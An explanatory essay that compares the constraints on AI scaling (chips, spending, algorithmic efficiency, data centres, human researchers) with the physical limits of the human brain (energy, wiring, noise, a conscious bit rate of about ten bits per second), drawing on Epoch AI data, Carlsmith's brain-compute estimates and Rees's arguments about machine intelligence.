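# Will hardware, engineers, money and demand limit AI more tightly than biology limits the human mind?

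## What does it mean for a constraint to bind AI scaling?

AI scaling means improving artificial intelligence (AI) systems by using more computation, data and money to train and run them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, credits scaling with the field's recent success. Scaling needs chips, electricity, buildings, skilled people and someone to pay for them, and any of these can run short. Human minds are limited by the brain's size, energy use and speed, and these limits hardly change from one generation to the next. Comparing the two takes care because "limit" can mean several different things.

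### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the amount of computation available or in use. It is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as multiplications, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers little by little until the model does well on its training data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so adding numbers to the model or using more data takes more FLOP, and so far it has usually made the model better. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on the inputs to AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

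Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money by dividing the FLOP in a run by the FLOP that one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Denain and Wu assume that they reach only 15% to 35% of their rated speed in most training. On the Nvidia chip used for their estimates, a run of 10^25 FLOP at 25% of rated speed and $2 an hour takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

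AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute builds the model that customers will use. Experimental compute tests research ideas before anyone commits to a full training run. Inference compute runs the finished model each time someone puts a question to it. The popular picture leaves out the experiments, and they are large. At OpenAI in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate, final training runs took only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that the company spent on compute for research and development. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the share was about 12% and 23%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that never came out. (These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so the final runs' share of the actual arithmetic is probably higher.)

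Epoch AI roughly estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute, $2.7 billion on inference for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Training, experiments and inference compete for chips, so a shortage can mean smaller models, fewer ideas tested or fewer customers served.

### Effective compute and its growth

Two models can use the same number of FLOP and differ greatly in quality, because methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In the usual example, the compute needed to match the score of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, has fallen by about 3x a year since then. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and methods by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. If a company doubles its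 compute, and its researchers find a way to train the same model with a third of the FLOP, its effective compute grows sixfold.

Genewein and colleagues build the growth of effective compute from three factors:

- Hardware gives about 1.5x more compute per dollar each year, a rate that goes back six decades.
- Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5x a year over the last decade.
- Algorithmic efficiency has improved about 3x a year.

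The factors multiply because there is more money, each dollar buys more FLOP, and each FLOP accomplishes more. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10x a year. Ten years at that rate would give a factor of ten billion.

Of the three numbers, the one for hardware is the best measured. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, which is almost exactly the long-run rate. But it grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures also use the chips' rated speeds, which are higher than the speeds they reach in a working data centre.

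The growth rate of spending depends on whose spending is counted. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also gives a figure of 2.5x a year, but it is for the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, which includes the hardware gain. Without that gain, spending grows only about 1.7x a year. The cost of frontier training runs grows much faster, by 3.5x a year, and their compute by 5x. (These figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.) Company totals are similar. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. So 2.5x is a reasonable middle value, but it looks too high for the whole industry at present and too low for the leaders.

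The estimate for algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of 2x to 6x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks directly by looking for newer models that match older ones with less compute. The savings ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x a year, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

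*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute the developer has to begin with. It estimates a decade of progress at about 3,360-fold, or 2.25x a year, compared with an earlier study's 22,000-fold, or 2.7x a year. For small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only 20-fold, or 1.35x a year, which is slower than hardware improves.

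Uncertainty about the algorithmic factor compounds over time. If the 1.5x and 2.5x factors stay fixed and the algorithmic factor is anywhere from 2x to 6x, effective compute grows by between 7.5x and 22.5x a year. After ten years, the high path is nearly 60,000 times the low one. The factors may not be independent either. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that researchers need growing compute to find better algorithms, but treats this as a key uncertainty. If they do need it, a halt in the supply of chips would lower the algorithmic factor too. Effective compute is also only an input, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in it brings exponential or merely linear growth in what AI can do.

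### When a constraint binds

Suppose a household has a washing machine that takes half an hour per load and a dryer that takes an hour. It can finish one load an hour, and a second washing machine would only leave more wet clothes waiting for the dryer. A second dryer would double the output to two loads an hour. A third would add nothing, because the washing machine would already be running constantly.

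At the start, the dryer is the binding constraint, meaning that loosening that limit would speed things up, while loosening the others would do little. The washing machine's speed was also a limit all along, but it didn't bind until the second dryer arrived.

Whether a shortage of one input can hold up a whole process depends on whether the other inputs complement it or substitute for it. Washers and dryers are complements, since extra washers are of little use without dryers. A dryer and a clothes line are substitutes, since either can dry the clothes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Its model treats human researchers, data, and training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs, and any of these can become a bottleneck if the others complement it strongly enough. Suppose that AI agents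 can write research code but have poor judgement about which experiments are worth running. A company that adds more agents must still wait for its researchers to choose the experiments. If the agents can make those choices too, they substitute for the researchers, and a shortage of researchers matters much less.

Cunningham and colleagues measure how much each input limits output by its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. In the one-dryer household, 1% more dryer capacity raises output by 1%, so the dryer's elasticity is one. The washing machine's is zero because extra washing capacity adds no output. The elasticities of real AI inputs presumably fall between zero and one. Several constraints can then partly bind at the same time, and "the" binding constraint is only the one with the largest effect.

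A constraint can also be either a rate limit or a ceiling. A slow dryer is a rate limit, because all the clothes get dry given enough hours. The size of the drum is a ceiling, because if a duvet is too big for it, neither more time nor a second machine of the same size will help. Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction between "fundamental limitations", which would bring AI progress to a plateau, and "mere frictions", which slow it without stopping it. They leave open which of their bottlenecks are fundamental limitations and which are frictions.

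The growth factors show how mild a rate limit can be. If spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips and better algorithms would still multiply to 4.5x a year, provided that the algorithmic gains continued. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious estimate, in which the compute cost of a fixed task falls 4x a year. Even at that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

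The answer also depends on the time period. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so this year's stock of large data centres is close to fixed no matter how much anyone offers to pay. Over ten years, the stock depends largely on money, permits and power.

Other constraints do not bind now but would later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five, and soon afterwards they can grow no faster than the total supply.

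Money limits scaling in a similar way. Capital expenditure on AI, meaning spending on chips, data centres and other long-lived assets, is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing 2.5x a year, it would match the whole of today's world output in about five years, so growth has to slow at some point. Epoch AI does not expect a "wall" when that happens, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

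### Two roles for human thought

Human cognition matters to this question both as a level of ability that machines might pass and as an input that AI developers still need to buy.

AI can be measured against several levels of human ability. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They set a far higher standard for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people can do more with better tools, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. In practice it is hard to tell when a machine has met even a modest standard. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including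 the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

AI scaling depends on human thought in at least three ways. People design chips, algorithms and experiments, check whether results are right, and decide which AI products are worth buying, and those purchases pay for the next round of chips. Genewein and colleagues expect that if machines take over much cognitive work cheaply, the tasks that still need a person will become economic bottlenecks. They also point out that even a superintelligence would need people to use it for things that people find worthwhile.

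Whether AI or the human mind is more tightly limited depends on the role human thought plays in the comparison. When human thought is the level AI has to pass, the brain's limits keep that level fixed and do not hold AI back. A shortage of chips delays the day AI passes it, but even if severe constraints slow AI's growth every year, AI will still get there unless it meets a ceiling below human level.

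Where human thought is an input to AI development, the brain's limits also constrain AI. If only a person can check a piece of work, and checking takes an hour, that hour can slow development just as a missing chip can. The two kinds of scarcity can then be compared directly, by asking whether 10% more chips would speed up progress more than 10% more of researchers' time would. Someone could consistently believe that biology sets the lower ceiling and that chips are still what holds AI back this year.

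A shortage of chips and a small skull are different kinds of limit. Chips can be bought, factories can make more of them, and each one adds to the total. The skull limits a single mind, and hiring a second person does not enlarge the first person's mind. It does add hours of work, though, and a group can do things that none of its members could do alone. Skull size therefore limits an AI company that is short of human thought only indirectly, because the company has a limited number of people who can each work a limited number of hours.

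The binding constraint on AI could be chips and the fast memory stacked beside them, electricity and data centres, the pace of algorithmic improvement, training data, or money from investors and customers. It could also be laws and deliberate pauses, engineers and researchers, the human attention spent checking and using what AI produces, or the time that experiments take in the physical world.

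## What limits a biological brain?

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Each neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a thin fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, junctions where a spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. This signalling takes energy, space and time, and the parts are so small that the random motion of molecules due to heat disturbs them. Reducing any one of these problems usually makes another worse.

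### Energy

The brain makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest, according to Douglas Fox's 2011 Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*. A body that burns 2,000 kilocalories a day runs at about 97 watts, of which the brain uses about 19. The usual round figure for the brain is 20 watts, though *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* attributes all 20 to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

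The brain uses most of its energy for signaling. When a neuron sends or receives a signal, charged atoms (ions) rush through its membrane, and the cell then has to pump them back. The neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used this to work out an energy budget. *Efficient Coding and Energy Efficiency Are Promoted by Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory* describes the method, which is to estimate how many sodium ions enter the cell and then how many molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, it takes to expel them. Synapses use the most energy, mainly because the receiving cell has to reverse the ion flows, as *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* explains. Fox puts communication at 80% of the energy used in the human cortex. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate by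 Levy and Calvert that communication between neurons uses 35 times as much energy as the computation itself.

A blowfly uses about 10,000 ATP molecules for each bit of visual information, which *Brain activity and cognition* notes is far above the thermodynamic minimum. Brains save energy mostly by having their neurons fire infrequently. The average neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, a figure that Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, take from Peter Lennie's work on the energy used by cortical activity. By comparison, strong stimulation can make the neurons that carry signals out of the eye fire 50 times a second.

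Food no longer tightly limits the brain for most people. If every neuron sent twice as many signals and the energy used for signalling doubled too, the brain would need another 16 watts, assuming that communication takes 80% of the whole brain's energy. That is about 330 kilocalories a day, or roughly a sandwich. An ape would find that much extra food hard to get. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later revision of Fox's article, reports the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the great apes spend about 9% of their calories on brains of 20 to 40 billion neurons, and forage for up to eight hours a day to do it. She believes that humans could support 86 billion only because their ancestors learned to cook, which gets more calories out of the same food. Food therefore probably limited the brain for most of its history, and people today still have the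 brains that evolved under that limit.

### Size, speed and noise

The most obvious obstacle to a bigger brain is birth, since the head has to fit through the mother's pelvis. Surgeons can get round that one. Heat is the next candidate, and it turns out to be a loose limit. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, a paper from the 1990s, calculate how much blood a larger brain would need to carry its heat away. Each doubling of the brain's radius doubles the share of its volume that blood vessels take up. That share is now about one-fourteenth, so three doublings would bring it to just over half. By then the brain would have about 250 times as much working tissue as it has now. (Their sums assume that the brain gives off 50 watts, well above the usual figure, so heat matters even less than they suggest.)

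Wiring causes trouble much sooner. Cochrane and colleagues imagine a brain with 10^15 synapses that has to compare each new signal with everything it has stored. If each element connects to 10,000 others, a signal can reach 10^8 of them in two steps and all of them in four. With fewer connections it needs more steps, and each step costs about 2 milliseconds at a synapse. With more connections the wires fill so much space that the signal spends its time travelling. They work out three cases, with signals that move at 10 metres a second:

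| Connections per element | Steps | Brain diameter | Time at synapses | Time in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (roughly human) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 10^15 (everything to everything) | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The model is crude, but it explains why a brain with every neuron connected to every other would be useless. It would be as long as a football pitch and take ten seconds to react.

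Thicker axons could help a larger brain keep up its speed, because they carry signals faster. But doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%, according to Fox. It also quadruples the axon's volume, which pushes everything else even further apart. Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, gives Fox the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If it grew enough to keep a larger brain equally well connected, with no added delay, it would push the halves so far apart that the gain would disappear.

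Evolution greatly increased signal speed with myelin, a fatty insulation around the axon. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that myelin makes signals about ten times faster in an axon of the same width, but a brain can get that gain only once. Insulated axons make up the white matter, which fills about half of the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*. As brains get larger, white matter grows faster than grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, so wiring takes up a larger share of the brain. A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but a cow is no cleverer than a mouse. Large brains cope by grouping neurons into dense local modules with few long-distance links between them.

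The brain's parts could instead be smaller and closer together, but noise limits how far they can shrink. A neuron produces its spikes with ion channels, proteins that open and close like valves, and heat alone can open one. A stiffer channel would open by accident less often, but it would take more energy to operate. Neurons signal reliably by having many channels, so that the accidental openings average out, but a very thin axon has room for only a few. Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel opening by accident can set off a false spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Laughlin concludes that the axons in grey matter are "pretty close to the physical limit".

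Primates fit more neurons into a given brain mass than most mammals do, because their neurons stay small in species with larger brains. An owl monkey has twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only 60% more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of 45 kilograms.

### Ten bits per second

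Zheng and Meister study the brain through behavior, asking how many different things a person could do in the next second. They express the answer in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick one possibility out of 1,024.

Typing shows how the estimate works. An expert copies 120 words a minute, which at 5 characters a word is 10 keystrokes a second. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries only about 1 bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter. So the typist handles about 10 bits a second. If every letter were a free choice among 26, each would carry 4.7 bits and the rate would be 47 bits a second. But typists rely on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. Most people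 type more slowly than an expert. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, which would be about 4 bits a second.

Slow fingers don't seem to be the explanation. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder took 5.5 seconds to memorise the arrangement, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

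Ten bits a second is a loose average, though. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second, for memorising binary digits or choosing which lamp has lit up, to 28–45 for reading and 39 for speech. The speech figure is probably too high, because it doesn't account for most of what a listener can predict from context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) uses a language model to allow for context and gets 13 bits a second for English conversation, which is an average rather than a limit. An order of magnitude is precise enough for Zheng and Meister because the gap they want to explain is far larger. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can pass on more than a billion bits a second, about 100 million times what a person acts on.

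The main published objection to these bit-rate estimates is that they leave out the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting those signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and J. Andrew Pruszynski have argued in print that this control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. But Sauerbrei calls the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". The objection therefore narrows the claim to deliberate thought and action, the part that matters for research and most office work.

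Another problem, raised by Jiang (2026) in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, is that all the measurements come from behaviour, so they could miss a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Nobody has measured such a stream. The rate is also a poor guide to how hard the brain is working. A chess player who takes ten minutes to choose among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits a second, but may have been thinking hard the whole time. The 10 bits a second limit how fast people take in information and make choices, not how much computation goes into each choice, so it makes no sense to compare them with a chip's FLOP per second.

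Conscious thought is also serial. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* describes a standard experiment in which people respond to two signals. When the second comes soon after the first, they answer the first on time and the second late, even if they see one signal and hear the other. Chess grandmasters, too, consider candidate moves one at a time.

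None of the physical limits above explains this. Zheng and Meister point out that a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. The prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and decisions, has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. "If we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel," Meister told Scientific American, the discrepancy would be smaller, and he calls it a deep mystery why we can't. If he is right, more neurons or more energy might not speed up deliberate thought, because neither is what limits it.

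### Memory, training and copying

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later argued for about four. These items are "chunks", each of which can hold a great deal of information. Training leaves the number of chunks about the same but lets each one hold more. A chess master, for example, remembers a position as a few familiar patterns, where a beginner sees two dozen separate pieces.

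People take years to learn. Someone who starts school at five and finishes a doctorate at 27 has trained for 22 years before becoming an independent researcher. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that a person who reads two books a week for 70 years will read only 7,280. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much, so on these figures a lifetime is far too short to fill the brain's storage.

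That conclusion depends on how much people learn without noticing. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Xie and Alanwar cite, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. Zheng and Meister reply that people retain almost none of it. They cite an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes rewired part of kittens' visual cortex. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and a brain that learned this change perfectly would have gained about 2 bits. This shows that simple statistics of images contain little information, but not that a child who watches cups fall off tables learns equally little. If children learn a lot this way, the lifetime total could be well above 4 gigabytes.

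Nobody can shorten the training by copying a skill from one brain to another. Xie and Alanwar write that two brains share no memory and can communicate only through one person's movements and the other's senses. According to Jiang, a better connection might not help with physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on her own hands and muscles, what she hears and how she corrects mistakes, so her pattern of brain activity would not fit someone with different hands. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write facts or abstract ideas into a brain.

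Existing brain interfaces transmit information slowly. In 2014 an experiment sent the word "hola" from a person in India to a person in France without either of them speaking or typing. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* reports that the message took 140 bits, because the researchers sent each of its 20 bits seven times to guard against errors. Implants do better, and one that decodes imagined handwriting reaches 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. That could change a paralysed person's life, but it is much slower than an ordinary typist.

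### Are humans already near the limit?

Cochrane and colleagues conclude that the human brain is "within 10 - 20%" of its maximum, but that number deserves little weight. Their own graph puts humans 20% to 30% below the best possible brain, which would have about twice the volume of today's. They also define intelligence by how much stored memory a brain can compare with a new input in a given time. They deliberately leave out how cleverly the brain then picks a response, so two brains could score the same and still differ enormously in what they can do.

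Their estimate of how extra size would affect performance is more useful. Once they allow for the extra blood vessels, a brain of four times the volume is only about 15% better on their measure, and one of eight times the volume is about 12% worse. Laughlin reaches a similar view from the study of noise and energy. He expects "a law of diminishing returns" and doubts that the brain faces a hard limit like the speed of light. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist, adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all evolved the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests that further evolution could improve little on them with the same materials. Together these arguments make a brain ten times better than today's look very unlikely, but they provide little evidence for or against one that is 30% better.

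The typical brain falls short of what biology allows, since some people can do mathematics that most cannot, with the same kind of neurons and a similar energy budget. Wiring may explain part of the difference. Fox's revised article cites a 2014 brain-imaging study in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and an earlier one in which those with the most direct connections had the best working memory. The earlier study had only 29 subjects, and neither shows that the wiring causes the ability. People differ only modestly in raw speed. Expert typists are a little over twice as fast as average ones, and even memory champions stay below 20 bits a second.

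There may be room to raise the average even if the top is fixed, and Cochrane and colleagues see this as the only role for drugs and genetic engineering. They argue that a tenfold improvement would require faster axons, faster synapses, shorter pulses and better cooling together. Genetic changes would also be slow, because a child conceived today with a better brain would not finish a doctorate until the 2050s. Implants could help adults sooner. Jiang expects them to bring early gains by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors, then diminishing returns as the limit becomes how fast a person forms and confirms intentions.

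### Getting round the limits of one brain

People have gained far more by working around the brain's limits than by changing the brain. Number words are one example. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers. Xie and Alanwar report that the Pirahã can match even large sets of objects one to one, but fail once they have to remember the quantity. A word such as "seventeen" helps people remember the quantity, and writing the number down preserves it even if everyone forgets.

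Mathematical notation takes this much further. Each definition gives a short name to something long, and later definitions build on that name. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checkable mathematics. As its definitions build on one another, their fully written-out length grows exponentially, while the length a reader sees stays about the same. Someone who can hold only a few items in working memory can therefore reason about objects whose full description would fill a book.

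Division of labour means nobody has to know everything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use both words correctly, because other people can tell them apart. Similarly, a bridge designer can rely on tables of steel strengths without knowing how to test steel.

These methods increase what people know collectively without making any individual faster. People still read at 28 to 45 bits a second, and speed readers who triple the usual pace understand less. Groups also face the same wiring problem as the brain. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so people in a large organisation can't all talk to each other. The organisation splits into departments with many links within them and few between them, as a large brain does with its regions. More of everyone's time then goes on meetings and reports, much as a larger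 brain gives more of its volume to white matter. But no skull limits an organisation's size, so it can keep adding people as long as each one contributes more than is lost to the extra coordination. It can also outlast its members if it keeps training replacements, which takes twenty-odd years for each person.

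## Are machines free of the brain's limits, and will they outgrow it?

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, expects machines to leave human thought far behind. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Organic brains have chemical and metabolic limits on their size and processing power, and humans may already be close to them.
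2. No such limits constrain silicon computers.
3. So the amount and intensity of machine thinking will eventually swamp that of human brains.

He thinks machines could develop as far beyond their present state as humans have developed beyond single-celled organisms. His later essay, *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, says future machines could surpass humans intellectually by as much as humans surpass slime mould. He guesses that machines may overtake humans in one or two centuries and then go on developing for billions of years. A fifty-year stall in AI would hardly matter on that timescale, so his argument can't be used to predict progress in any particular decade.

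The first premise holds up fairly well, since bigger brains run into wiring delays and smaller parts run into noise. The second is true in the narrow sense that a chip has no metabolism. But the conclusion also requires that computers' own limits lie well above human level, that people keep building and paying for the machines, and that the extra computation leads to better thinking, which depends on software.

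Rees's claims about the "amount" and "intensity" of machine thinking are also separate. Software can be copied, so enough chips could do more hours of thinking than all of humanity, even if no single machine were cleverer than a person. But Rees also expects machines to have insights as far beyond people as string theory is beyond a mouse, and copying software alone can't produce such insights.

### Advantages of a digital mind

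The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known list of machine advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A digital mind's hardware can have more and faster parts than a brain, faster signals between them, more memory and greater reliability. Its software is easy to edit and copy, the copies can share goals and memories, and programmers can add modules for tasks that brains handle badly. Genewein and colleagues give a similar list and add that every advantage on it grows with compute. Faster computers also help people, but they help AI systems more.

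| | AI system | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Takes in several books in seconds | Reads at 28–45 bits a second |
| Internal speed | Rises with faster chips or more of them | Hardly changes |
| Working memory | Grows with the hardware | About four to seven items |
| Change of hardware | Can move to a newer computer | Stays in one body |
| Copying | Exact copies, including everything learned | None; each expert trains for about 20 years |
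| Shared learning | Copies can pool what they learn directly | Speech, writing and demonstration |

Copying probably matters most. A company that needs a thousand people with a rare skill has to find them or wait two decades for others to grow up and train. If it has a model with that skill, it needs only enough chips to run a thousand copies. The copies can also learn together. Each copy calculates how its internal numbers should change, and the developer averages those changes and applies the result to every copy. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of what someone else did is sometimes not enough to learn how to make decisions.

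The usual argument about speed compares transistors with neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online notes to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in round numbers that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a fast neuron fires about a hundred times a second. If it takes a thousand transistor steps in sequence to do the work of one spike, a machine running a billion steps a second does the work of a million spikes a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

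That argument is about what physics allows, and present systems come nowhere near it. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, Astra takes roughly 40 minutes on a task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A machine that worked 10,000 times as fast as a person would do more than three years of office work in that time.

High bandwidth might even be a weakness. Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people build deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can take in all the raw data is under less pressure to simplify, and may never learn to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to reason with human simplifications, but say they don't know whether that is enough.

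### How much computing matches a brain?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough. His main method starts with the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that reach the brain's synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each. That gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

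Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper bound on its computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, that is also the most FLOP per second the brain could be doing the equivalent of. Neurons use far more than the minimum energy per bit, so the true figure is probably much lower. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. He also warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

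Nvidia rates its B200, a current Blackwell chip, at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, with a power draw of about 1,000 watts. At 25% of its rated speed, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, a B200 performs about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

| If a brain is worth (FLOP per second) | B200 chips to match it | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1/56 of one | 18 watts |
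| 10^15 | 1.8 | 1.8 kilowatts |
| 10^17 | 180 | 180 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 1.8 million | 1.8 gigawatts |

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers favours the bottom row. According to *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, he considers even 10^21 an underestimate, and thinks a brain-like machine therefore can't be built this century. One commenter objects that he assumes programmers can't find short cuts where evolution used brute force. A more direct reply, based on the table, is that 1.8 million chips, with cooling and other equipment, would fill two or three gigawatt-scale data centres, and companies now build centres of that size in about two years. A single mind that needed all those chips would be absurdly expensive, but it wouldn't have to wait until next century.

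Machines compare less well with the brain on memory. A B200 has about 190 gigabytes of fast memory. Zheng and Meister allow up to 50 terabytes for the brain's synapses, and storing that much would take about 260 chips, even if two could do the arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that needed 10,000 terabytes for its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so he regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

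Matching the brain's FLOP per second would not by itself give a machine the brain's abilities. A chip can do as many operations per second multiplying random numbers as running a language model. Carlsmith's figures assume a machine that already has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. AI developers create it by training, which takes far more arithmetic than running the trained model once. One image-recognition model that he cites needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

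Even so, a shortage of training compute doesn't seem to explain what machines lack. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as many, yet an ordinary thirty-year-old still does many things better. If these figures are right, the brain's advantage lies in how it learns. The advantage would lie in its hardware if Dettmers's higher estimate of the brain's speed is right, because the brain would then have done about 2,000 times as much arithmetic as Grok 4's training run.

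### Energy and data

The brain runs on only 20 watts, and the machine in the 10^15 row of the table draws about 90 times as much. Energy per task also depends on time, so the machine uses less energy than the brain if it finishes more than 90 times sooner. That is why a pocket calculator uses much less energy than a person doing long multiplication. On a job that takes the brain and the machine an hour each, the brain uses far less.

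Training makes the difference much larger. On B200s at the speed above, a run the size of Grok 4's would use about 250 million kilowatt-hours, while a brain uses about 5,300 in its first thirty years. But a developer can train a model once and then copy it, while every human brain has to start from nothing. If the developer made 47,000 copies, the training energy per copy would be about the same as the energy a brain uses in those thirty years.

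People also need much less text. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in inventing modern AI, says that a typical large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports that a person reading twelve hours a day would need 400,000 years to read them. LeCun also said in a talk in Seoul that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

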